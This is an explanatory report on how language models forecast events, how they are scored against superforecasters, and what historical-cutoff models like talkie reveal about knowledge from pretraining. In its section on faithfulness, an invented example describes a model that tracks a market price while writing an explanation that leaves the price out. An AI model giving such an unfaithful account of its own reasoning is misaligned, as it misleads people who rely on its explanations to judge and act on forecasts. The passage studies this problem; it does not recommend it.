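# Language models as forecasters: where their knowledge comes from and how far their stated reasoning explains their predictions

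## How a language model makes a forecast, and how well it does

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer a question about a future event with a probability, and researchers have been measuring how accurate these probabilities are since at least 2022. The method comes from human forecasting tournaments. Organisers write questions with a deadline and a precise test for what counts as Yes, forecasters give a probability for each one, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in such tournaments, have become the usual human benchmark for language models.

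By late 2026, the best systems built on language models score about as well as these people on standard questions. It is less clear where a model gets the knowledge behind its forecasts, or whether the explanation it writes with a forecast describes how it produced that forecast. Following a single question through a model introduces most of the terms needed to discuss both issues.

### From question to probability

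Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a seasonal tournament called FutureEval for forecasting bots. One of its questions in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15 of that year.

To answer such a question, a model can draw first on what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of its training. Developers give the model a very large body of text and have it predict each piece from the text before it. After each round of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Predicting text about companies requires information about them, so the weights come to store a good deal of it, such as what a registration statement is or how long firms usually take between the first rumours and the filing. Parametric knowledge is information that a model can draw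 from its weights without finding it in the prompt, the text it receives as input.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. This date is imprecise. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders usually estimate it from the time range of the pretraining data, and that later stages of training may add newer facts. Still, a model with a cutoff in mid-2025 would contain almost no information about OpenAI's plans in February 2026.

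Retrieval fills the gap by searching for recent documents, usually news, and adding them to the prompt before the model forecasts. Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots in the tournament, each running a different model on the same prompt of about thirty lines, which Metaculus has published. It tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. The prompt then gives the question, some background, the exact criteria for Yes and No, a news summary credited to a "research assistant", and the day's date. The model has to write down how much time remains, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No, and one that ends in Yes. Metaculus also advises that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. The last line of the model's answer must be a percentage.

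Whatever the model writes before or with that percentage is its stated reasoning, which researchers also call a chain of thought or reasoning trace. The model generates the percentage itself the same way it generates any other text. Because generation is partly random, the same prompt may yield 9% on one run and 15% on the next, so a typical Metaculus bot forecasts five times and submits an aggregate. Elicitation covers the choice of prompt, answer format, and method for combining several answers.

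Other teams use different methods. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) describes two that were then tied for the best machine score on a major benchmark. The AI company xAI gave its Grok model the question, web search and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi, a forecasting company, built a longer pipeline. It breaks the question into sub-questions, searches for news on each, filters the results for relevance and recency, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning and choose the final forecast. If the question comes from a prediction platform and the forecast differs greatly from the market price, a model can review and adjust the forecast. Some developers also train their models on past questions and reward them for assigning higher probability to what happened,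 a method called outcome training.

### Scoring a single forecast

The standard measure for yes/no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

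The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *f*. The score to expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term on the right depends only on the event. The first is zero when *f* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21, but exaggerating to 0.9 raises the expected score to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

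The term *p*(1 − *p*) also means that some questions are harder than others. Everybody can score close to zero on a near-certain event, but even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on a coin toss. Comparing two forecasters' average scores is therefore fair only if they answered the same questions or the scores are corrected for difficulty. Much of the argument over whether machines have caught up with people is about that correction.

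### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen about as often as its stated probabilities predict. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability should happen. The table shows an invented forecaster's answers to 100 questions.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 15% | 5 points |
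| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points |

This forecaster is overconfident at both ends. Expected calibration error is the average of the gaps, each weighted by the share of questions given that forecast: 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 15 = 8 points, or 0.08. Real forecasts take many values, so researchers first sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and the result depends somewhat on the bin boundaries they choose.

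A forecaster can have a low calibration error without being useful. In the invented set, 46 of the 100 events happened. A second forecaster who answered 46% to every question would have a calibration error of zero but would give no indication of which events to expect. This forecaster's Brier score would be 0.248, worse than the overconfident first forecaster's 0.186 and barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Correcting the first forecaster's calibration, by changing each 10% to 15% and each 90% to 75%, would improve its Brier score only to 0.176. Most of a forecaster's value lies in telling likely events from unlikely ones. In Metaculus's spring 2026 season, 67% of the yes/no questions resolved No, so a program that answered 33% every time would also have looked perfectly calibrated without using any information about the individual questions.

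### Accurate, convincing and faithful

Scores of this kind apply only to the numerical forecast, so the reasoning stated alongside it needs a different standard. Stated reasoning is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the forecast. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the forecast turns out right or whether a reader finds the explanation persuasive.

A forecast can be accurate and its explanation convincing even when the explanation is unfaithful. In an invented example, a model has to forecast whether a central bank will cut its interest rate in March. The prompt contains several news articles and the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. The price implies an 84% chance of a cut. The model answers 85%, and explains that inflation has fallen for four months, unemployment is rising and the governor has hinted at a cut. The bank cuts in March,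 so the forecast was accurate, and an economist might well find the explanation convincing. An experimenter then runs the same prompt again, changing only the market price, to 40%. The model gives the same explanation but answers 41%. The explanation was unfaithful because it left out the market price, which had changed the forecast. If the model had written only that it stayed close to the market price, its explanation would have been less detailed but faithful.

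Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), found that the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with market forecasts when its prompt included them. The model gave the market's exact figure on 26 of 122 questions, and half of all its answers were within 0.5 percentage points of the market's.

Other systems do name the market in their explanations. *Not So Fast* (July 2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, describes how the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". That may well be accurate, but confirming it would require removing the trackers and checking whether the forecast changed. Researchers have since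 built experiments on this principle.

This distinction matters to anyone who acts on forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that a bare probability is hard to use because decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. Someone who trusted the invented explanation above would watch the inflation figures for signs that the forecast should change, but the model's forecast would change with the betting.

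A model's accuracy is little help in judging whether its stated reasoning is faithful. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models twice each, once at a standard setting and once at a setting that lets the model reason longer before it answers. All eight scored better with longer reasoning, but their explanations could still have left out much of what mattered to the forecasts.

### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

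The best-known comparison between language models and superforecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks it releases new questions about events that have not happened yet, so no training corpus can contain the answers.

Half of the 500 questions in a round are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated data series using fixed templates. One from September 2025 was whether riots in the Philippines over the next 30 days would exceed their average over the previous year. The other half are market questions, drawn from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether US health authorities would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. Dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before, which a program can do quickly. Market questions more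 often call for judgement about a one-off event. The two kinds overlap, though. Good Judgment objects that the market half includes questions such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which climate data can largely answer.

The gap between superforecasters and the best models has narrowed quickly. In the benchmark's first round in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every model (p < 0.001). By October 2025, the superforecasters' median had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model had a score of 0.101. In January 2026 the gap was 0.017, and Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that it would vanish around November.

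The change came sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters' median. The p-value, roughly the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the hypothesis were true, was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data do not show a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. On market questions Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters. On a preliminary leaderboard that counts only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above them.

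The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical extrapolation used to compare them with today's systems grows less reliable with time. It also notes that results may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the institute thinks the evidence better supports the systems matching superforecasters than beating them.

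The extrapolation is necessary because the superforecasters and the current systems answered no questions in common. On market questions, the institute subtracts the market's Brier score, so a forecaster earns credit only for improving on the market price. On dataset questions, it estimates difficulty statistically from how well all forecasters did, and chains of models that answered overlapping sets of questions link the 2024 results to those from 2026.

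Good Judgment considers the comparison unsound. Its main objection is that the human baseline was fixed in July 2024, while the machines improve every month. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although randomised trials have found that teams outperform individuals. Good Judgment's earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), also noted that the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions are now public, so developers can prepare for them as the 2024 forecasters could not. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the point about the date, and the point about teamwork fairly describes how the study ran. ForecastBench supports the claim that the leading systems match the median of superforecasters working mostly alone in mid-2024, but it does not test them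 against a team that discusses and revises its forecasts.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different doubt, about how much a good score on market questions adds to the market price. It reanalysed 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions and compared each forecaster with the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did reliably worse than the price, and none did reliably better after correction for running 527 tests. The superforecasters and Cassi, the two at the centre of the dispute, came closest to doing so. On the 57 market questions that have resolved since 2024, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 against the market's 0.100, an advantage of 0.017; Cassi's advantage on its own questions was 0.022. The superforecasters had seen the market price too, and some cited it in their rationales. Parity on market questions therefore means that the best people and the best system each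 add a similar, modest amount to a price that both could see.

Ordinary models forecast much better when the prompt includes the market price. ForecastBench now reports results on the Brier Index, which converts a Brier score *B* into 100 × (1 − √*B*), so that always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Dominus looked at the institute's baseline models, which answer identical questions with and without the market price in the prompt. They scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so a respectable score can depend largely on that one number. These models had no access to news, so the figures do not describe systems like Cassi's.

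The institute scheduled a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. People were not yet discussing its results on 19 November, when Alexander (2026) still cited the July comparison in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that machines equal or beat top human forecasters.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

FutureEval avoids the problem of the ageing baseline because people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus recruits ten professionals from the most accurate forecasters on its platform. To pick their opponents without bias, it ranks the bots on questions that the professionals never see and forms a team from the top ten. It then compares the two teams on the questions they share, which numbered 99 in spring 2026. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

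Metaculus uses a logarithmic score for the comparison. On a question that resolves Yes, the bot team receives 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the bots' probability and *h* is the professionals'. A score of zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the average score for each season so far.

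| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20.03 corresponds to bots putting about 57% on the true outcome when the professionals put 70%, and a score of −0.26 corresponds to bots putting 69.8% on it. The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points per question is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), and so is the bots' improvement since the spring (p = 0.784). The bots' large improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026, and it made one of Good Judgment's arguments out of date. In July the company could still cite Metaculus as evidence that professionals led "by a large margin", but Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*,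 which reported the spring results, appeared in September.

The best people still forecast better than the best individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and people took six of the top ten places on a joint leaderboard, down from nine in the spring. Luck affects these individual rankings more than it affects the team comparison. Part of the bots' strength as a team comes from pooling their forecasts. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Pooling helps only when the team's members are good, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer.

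The contest is limited to questions that resolve within months, and with only 99 questions the margin of error is wide. The 95% interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. That season, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the average was nearly level because many of the bots' wins were larger.

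Bots have also done well in open competition. On 20 August 2026, they held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for people and bots that was still running. A bot from the forecasting company Preseen had come third in the previous Cup. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results and does not treat them as proof that bots are as good as human forecasters.

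These standings all cover ordinary questions about whether something will happen or what a figure will be. There is less evidence on conditional questions, such as how a given election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, and it is less favourable to the models. Alexander reports that about a year before his November overview, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. The researchers he spoke to still placed AI systems below top superforecasters on them.

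## What pretraining teaches: models that have read nothing after 1930

A language model learns in pretraining how events usually unfold, and it can use this knowledge to forecast. Researchers cannot easily measure how much foresight this gives an ordinary model, because its training text covers nearly every past event they could ask about. Even when the prompt tells the model to ignore what happened later, the outcome it learned can still influence its answer. Several groups have therefore trained models only on text from before a chosen date, in one case the end of 1930.

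### How predicting text teaches frequencies

Before training, software divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, give the standard formula for the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

*L*(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *p* for the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, and E for an average over the training text. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and less probable tokens add more.

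Each token adds its surprisal to the loss, measured in bits when the logarithms are in base 2. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and each further bit halves the probability. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) treats surprisal as a model's counterpart to the time a person takes to read a word. Like the Brier score, this loss is strictly proper, which means that a model minimises it only by giving each continuation the probability with which it occurs in the text.

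Suppose the training text contains 1,000 news reports about dockworkers who have threatened to strike by a certain date, and 800 go on to describe a settlement and 200 a walkout. If the model always gives a settlement a probability of 50%, its penalty for predicting the outcome averages 1 bit per report. At 80%, the average penalty is 0.72 bits. At 95%, it is 0.92 bits, because the penalty for each walkout is then very large. Training therefore pushes the model towards 80%, the frequency in the reports.

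The loss falls further if the model uses other details. Suppose the union has already rejected two offers in 200 of the reports, and 120 of those disputes end in a walkout.

| Reports | Number | Walkouts | Best probability of a walkout | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union has rejected two offers | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| Other reports | 800 | 80 | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| All reports, ignoring the offers | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0.72 bits |

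A model that distinguishes the two groups has an average loss of 0.57 bits instead of 0.72, so training favours weights that respond to the rejected offers. Learning the usual order of events also lowers the loss. If mediators usually arrive shortly before the two sides extend a deadline, the model should give an extension a higher probability after a report that mentions mediators. Learning the consequences of events helps too, since articles from the week after a walkout tend to describe ships waiting offshore.

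A model could predict recurring situations from memorised associations. A strike at a port that has never had one is harder to predict, and it helps to have stored something general, such as that cargo needs people to unload it. Chopra (2026), in *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them*, argues that to predict such varied text a model must infer the hidden causes that generate it. This claim is too strong, because training reinforces any pattern that predicts the text, and a correlation works as well as a cause wherever the two give the same predictions. In the invented reports, rejecting two offers might provoke a walkout, or it might only be a sign of an angry union. If a new law required every union to reject two offers before it could go to arbitration, a model that had stored only the correlation would forecast far too many strikes.

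A model also has to turn what it has stored into a written answer. It might give a walkout a 10% probability when continuing a news report, but the pretraining loss does not require it to write "10%" when someone asks for a forecast. The accuracy of the written percentage depends partly on the prompt and later training.

### Where text and events diverge

Newspapers report the unusual more often than the ordinary. Suppose 10,000 strikes were threatened and 200 led to walkouts, and that newspapers covered every walkout but only 800 of the 9,800 settlements. A model that fitted the resulting 1,000 reports perfectly would put the chance of a walkout at 20%, ten times the true rate of 2%. Other text can correct some of this error, because the model also has to predict tables of labour statistics, which may contain the true rate. But a question about a strike may still bring out the rate from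 the news instead of the one from the table. Metaculus advises its bots to give extra weight to the status quo, which works against this kind of error.

Likely wording is also different from a likely event. The probability that a model assigns to a description depends on two things:

*p*(description) = *p*(event) × *p*(wording | event)

"The strike ended on Friday" and "Longshoremen ratified the accord" may describe the same outcome, but the first is much more common English. A sentence's surprisal, measured in bits, is the sum of the surprisal of the event and that of the wording given the event, so a high total can come from either or both. Some text, including novels, rumours and propaganda, also describes things that never happened. Training teaches a model to distinguish such text from accurate reports only where doing so helps it predict the next token.

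### talkie and events after 1930

The largest model with an early cutoff is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States. This leaves nearly a century of later events on which to test the model.

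In an early test of how well talkie anticipates the future, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", measured how surprising each was to the model, and averaged the results by decade. They measured surprise in bits per byte, the total surprisal of a text divided by its length, which allows comparison between descriptions of different lengths. In ordinary English, each letter or space takes one byte.

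Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, give the formula:

bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a description is the sum of its token losses, calculated with natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. If two descriptions of *n* bytes differ by *d* bits per byte, the model gave the one with fewer bits per byte a probability 2^(*dn*) times as high. For descriptions of 100 bytes, a difference of 0.1 bits per byte is 10 bits in total, a ratio of 1,024 to 1.

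Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise with different events. They took 2,344 event descriptions from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries and gave them to several models with historical cutoffs, including their own TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. The table gives the scores of three of these models before any training in conversation.

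| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Bits per byte, events before cutoff | Bits per byte, events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 1.138 | 1.605 |

For talkie the difference is 0.467 bits per byte. Over a description of 100 characters, this makes the later event about 100 trillion times less probable. Ratios this large probably result largely from details that nobody could have forecast, such as the surname of a politician who was still a child in 1930.

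The surprise of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model trained on text about nearly all these events, stayed roughly flat over time and fell slightly for recent periods. Descriptions of later events are therefore unlikely to be harder for every model to predict, and the rise in the historical models' surprise depends on what they have read.

### Foresight, leaks and new words

Comparing events before and after the cutoff mostly tests memory. Because talkie was trained on text about many of the events before 1931, it has stored their descriptions and finds them unsurprising. Only the part of the curve after the cutoff could show foresight. There, surprise kept rising for decades, as one would expect if text from 1930 contains a good deal of information about the mid-1930s and much less about the 1960s. If text from before 1931 gave no help with the future, surprise should have jumped immediately after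 the cutoff and then stayed level. Researchers have also measured a decline in ordinary models' performance after their cutoffs, using questions from daily news.

However, a gradual rise could have other causes, such as text from after 1930 that got into the training data by mistake. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to detect anachronistic documents, but it missed some. Such documents can be modern ones with wrong dates, or old books with new introductions and footnotes. Asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who was elected in 1932, and listed several of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks would lower the model's surprise at events of the 1930s and 1940s in particular, so they could make its foresight appear to last longer than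 it does and help explain why the increase was so pronounced in the 1950s.

The leaks may be too small to account for much of the curve. Luo and colleagues asked the conversational version of talkie about 1,025 events from after its cutoff, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained correct, specific information beyond what the question had supplied. Only 0.9% of the answers did, and the figure rounded to zero when they also required the correct year. But the test can miss much of what talkie has read. The model met the stricter standard only 34.5% of the time on events from before the cutoff, many of which it must have read about. A leaked document could therefore make a description of an event less surprising to the model without enabling it to answer a question about that event.

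Changes in language are harder to rule out. Words such as "television" and "astronaut" were rare or absent in 1930, so they add many bits to a model's score even if the model gives the event a high probability. In the Wikipedia test, the date also adds to the score, because the measured text includes the year and a number like 1969 seldom appears in books from before 1931. New vocabulary accumulates over decades, so it could produce a gradual rise by itself. The plateau is equally consistent with this explanation and with the idea that models eventually lose the ability to foresee events.

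Prose style matters too, though perhaps less for talkie than for other historical models. Luo and colleagues rewrote 2,048 multiple-choice questions about everyday activities in the style of the 1800s, so that someone "baking cookies" might be baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. talkie's rose only from 51.2% to 52.3%, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy here depends on which answer a model ranks highest, so it could stay the same even if the older style made every answer more surprising to the model. Style may therefore still affect talkie's bits per byte.

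*A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026), which grew out of the work that inspired talkie's test, describes a model trained to predict both a document's contents and its publication date. Duderstadt and Helm then used a statistical method to separate changes over time from several sources of anachronism, a correction the talkie test did not make.

A simpler approach would be to compare two outcomes described in the same words. Suppose a model with a 1930 cutoff had a surprisal of 40 bits for "Germany invades Poland" and 42 bits for "Poland invades Germany". The vocabulary, length and style are identical, so most of the difference should come from the events. A two-bit difference would mean that the model gave the German invasion four times the probability, or 80% to 20% if exactly one of the two had to happen. Researchers could compute a Brier score directly from these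 probabilities, but not from an average for a decade. The published curve shows that text from before 1931 helps less and less in predicting descriptions of later events, but it does not measure how often talkie would pick the right outcome.

### The twin trained on the web

Levine and colleagues also trained a second 13-billion-parameter model on modern web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. It did better than talkie on average in standard tests. The two models were similar on core language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap between them.

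The remaining gap could come from scanning errors rather than from less informative writing in 1930. Talkie's training text comes from scanned pages, and scanning software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text transcribed from scans by conventional software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, for the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. An archive of old books also covers different subjects from the web, so comparing the twins does not isolate the effect of the cutoff date.

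But talkie does better than its twin on questions about the period its text covers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) draws 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Its likelihood score compares the probability a model gives to the original answer with the probability it gives to answers that are wrong or in the wrong style for the period. On this score, talkie chose correctly on 39.5% of the fill-in-the-gap questions and its twin on 18.2%. On questions of knowledge and inference, the figures were 44.0% and 34.1%.

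Two models with the same design can therefore make very different predictions if they are trained on different text. But some of talkie's advantage may come from having memorised some of the source text. Underwood and colleagues drew many of their sources from a collection of Harvard library books, and talkie's makers credit the organisation behind that collection as a data source. The memorisation checks in *Chronologic* covered four modern models but not talkie.

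Some of what talkie learned carries over to tasks that did not exist in 1930. Its makers gave models with the same 1930 cutoff a few example Python programs, then asked them to write new ones. The models solved a small share of the problems, far fewer than models trained on the web, and improved slowly with size. One solution reversed a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus sign. All the correct solutions were either one-line programs or small changes to the examples, so they are evidence of only very modest generalisation.

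Asking talkie for forecasts in conversation poses another difficulty, because modern models helped train its conversational version. Levine and colleagues trained this version on old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopaedias to avoid modern examples, but then used Anthropic's Claude models to rate its answers and take part in practice conversations. They acknowledge that this gives it some modern habits, and an earlier version wrote in the style of online lists after this training. TypewriterLM's developers were stricter and accepted a training response only if its words came from the historical source, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

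The makers hoped to release a larger talkie, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, in the summer of 2026. They wanted it partly to measure how forecasting improves with model size and worsens over longer horizons. They appear not to have released it by early December. Levine and colleagues still described it as planned in mid-September, and the makers' list of downloadable models, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, contains only models with 13 billion parameters.

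### Models with a series of cutoffs

One way to reduce the problem of changing vocabulary is to test models with different cutoffs on the same event. Ranke-4B, which Luo and colleagues attribute to a team of economic historians, is a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could give each model the same description of an event in 1950. Because the wording would be identical, any fall in surprise at later cutoffs would have to come from the added text, though part of the fall would still reflect new words becoming familiar.

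Finance researchers have built similar series for recent years to avoid the same problem, which economists call lookahead bias. A trading strategy may look profitable on news from 2015 only because its model was trained on text about what happened to the companies afterwards. Kelly and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text in date order, saving copies as training reached successive dates between 2013 and 2024. Their working paper's abstract describes monthly copies, but the July 2026 version of the paper describes yearly ones and uses them for its trading test.

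That test used company news from 2014 to May 2020. The researchers gave each year's articles to the copy of the model saved at the end of the previous year. Rather than a forecast, they took the model's embedding of each article, a list of 4,096 numbers from its last layer that represents the text. They averaged the embeddings by company and month, and removed the part that well-known company characteristics could predict. Each of the 4,096 numbers then served as a signal for which shares to buy or sell, and a statistical procedure combined the signals using only returns from earlier months.

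The researchers judged the results by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its volatility. The portfolios from the 4-billion-parameter models had Sharpe ratios of around 1.0 to 1.5, compared with about 0.7 for an older and smaller date-limited model called ChronoGPT. They performed about as well as portfolios from the final copy of the model, which had read text from after the test period. So in this test the models did not need later text to extract useful signals from the news.

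Trading tests have given mixed results. *DatedGPT* (2026), by Yan, Tang and colleagues, had models judge the sentiment of headlines. For each model, it compared the version from the year before the headline with the latest version in the series, which had read about later events. The latest version had the higher Sharpe ratio every time.

| Model | Sharpe ratio, copy from the year before | Sharpe ratio, latest copy |
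|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| The same model after training to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| DatedGPT, instruction-following version | 3.20 | 3.65 |

The difference in method may explain part of the disagreement. A model judging a headline can draw directly on its memory of what happened to the company, whereas the embeddings pass through a further statistical step that uses only past returns. The latest of the 4-billion-parameter models has also trained on more text overall than the earlier copies, so some of its advantage may come from better general skill with language rather than from the later text.

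An earlier test, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), covered a longer period, from January 2007 to July 2023. A version of ChronoGPT sorted headlines into favourable, unfavourable and unclear news, and a portfolio that bought shares with favourable news and bet against those with unfavourable news had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95. One comparison model without a strict cutoff did worse and two larger ones did better, with ratios up to 1.76. The paper attributes the gap to model size and a lookahead bias that it describes as modest. Because the three papers build their portfolios differently, their ratios cannot be compared with one another.

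These tests show that a model can forecast by applying what it learned before its cutoff to later news, but not that it could have made the same forecasts without that news. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the later statistical step, not the model, learned from share prices which news was good. On seven tests of common-sense reasoning and knowledge, the best date-limited model averaged 58.1%, while Google's Gemma-3-4B, which is the same size but has no date limit, averaged 69.2%. Avoiding later text had little to do with this difference. Kelly and colleagues attribute most of this kind of gap to the scale of training, though their own models do not close it.

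### Tracing an answer to its source

If researchers could identify the training documents behind an answer, they could check whether a forecast came from earlier cases or from a leak. Luo and colleagues tried this for facts from after TypewriterLM's 1913 cutoff. The model correctly dated the founding of the Czechoslovak republic to 1918, and they found a likely source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The library catalogue dated every volume to the series' first year, so later volumes had passed the filter. An earlier version of the model described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the probable source was a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. They had not yet found a source for the model's correct date for the founding of the International Labour Organization.

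Even a close match leaves some doubt about the source of an answer. The model gave 27 November as the day of the Czechoslovak proclamation, while the passage from the mineral survey gives 18 October. That volume put text about the republic in the training data, but the model may have drawn its answer from somewhere else. To confirm the source, the researchers would have to retrain the model without that volume and ask the same question.

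Those traces concern leaked facts. Neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues trace a forecast to particular training documents. That would be harder, because a leaked fact may come from a single page, but a forecast can rest on a frequency spread across thousands of pages. In the invented strike example, removing one of the 200 reports of a walkout would lower the model's best estimate only from 20.0% to 19.9%, so no single document would explain the forecast. A model might still write that most threatened strikes end in a settlement. That sentence could describe the frequency that produced its number, but the model could equally have written it because articles about strikes often contain one like it.

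## How forecasts worsen after the knowledge cutoff: questions from daily news

Talkie was trained on very old text, but most forecasting systems use models trained on recent web pages. For these, the main concern is how quickly forecasts worsen as events move further past the knowledge cutoff. In 2024, researchers at New York University built the Daily Oracle benchmark to measure this, using questions generated automatically from each day's news. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) used it to test eight models of the time on events from January 2020 to December 2024.

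### Turning each day's news into questions

The articles come from CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR. For each day the software picks six, three at random and three from the most heavily reported stories. A language model summarises them and discards any that report nothing new. A stronger model then writes two true-false and two multiple-choice questions about each remaining article. It also supplies the answers and, for each multiple-choice question, three wrong options. One true-false question must have the answer Yes and the other No. A model then gives each question 0 to 2 points on seven criteria, such as whether anyone could have known the answer before the article appeared. Only questions that score at least 13 of the 14 possible points are kept.

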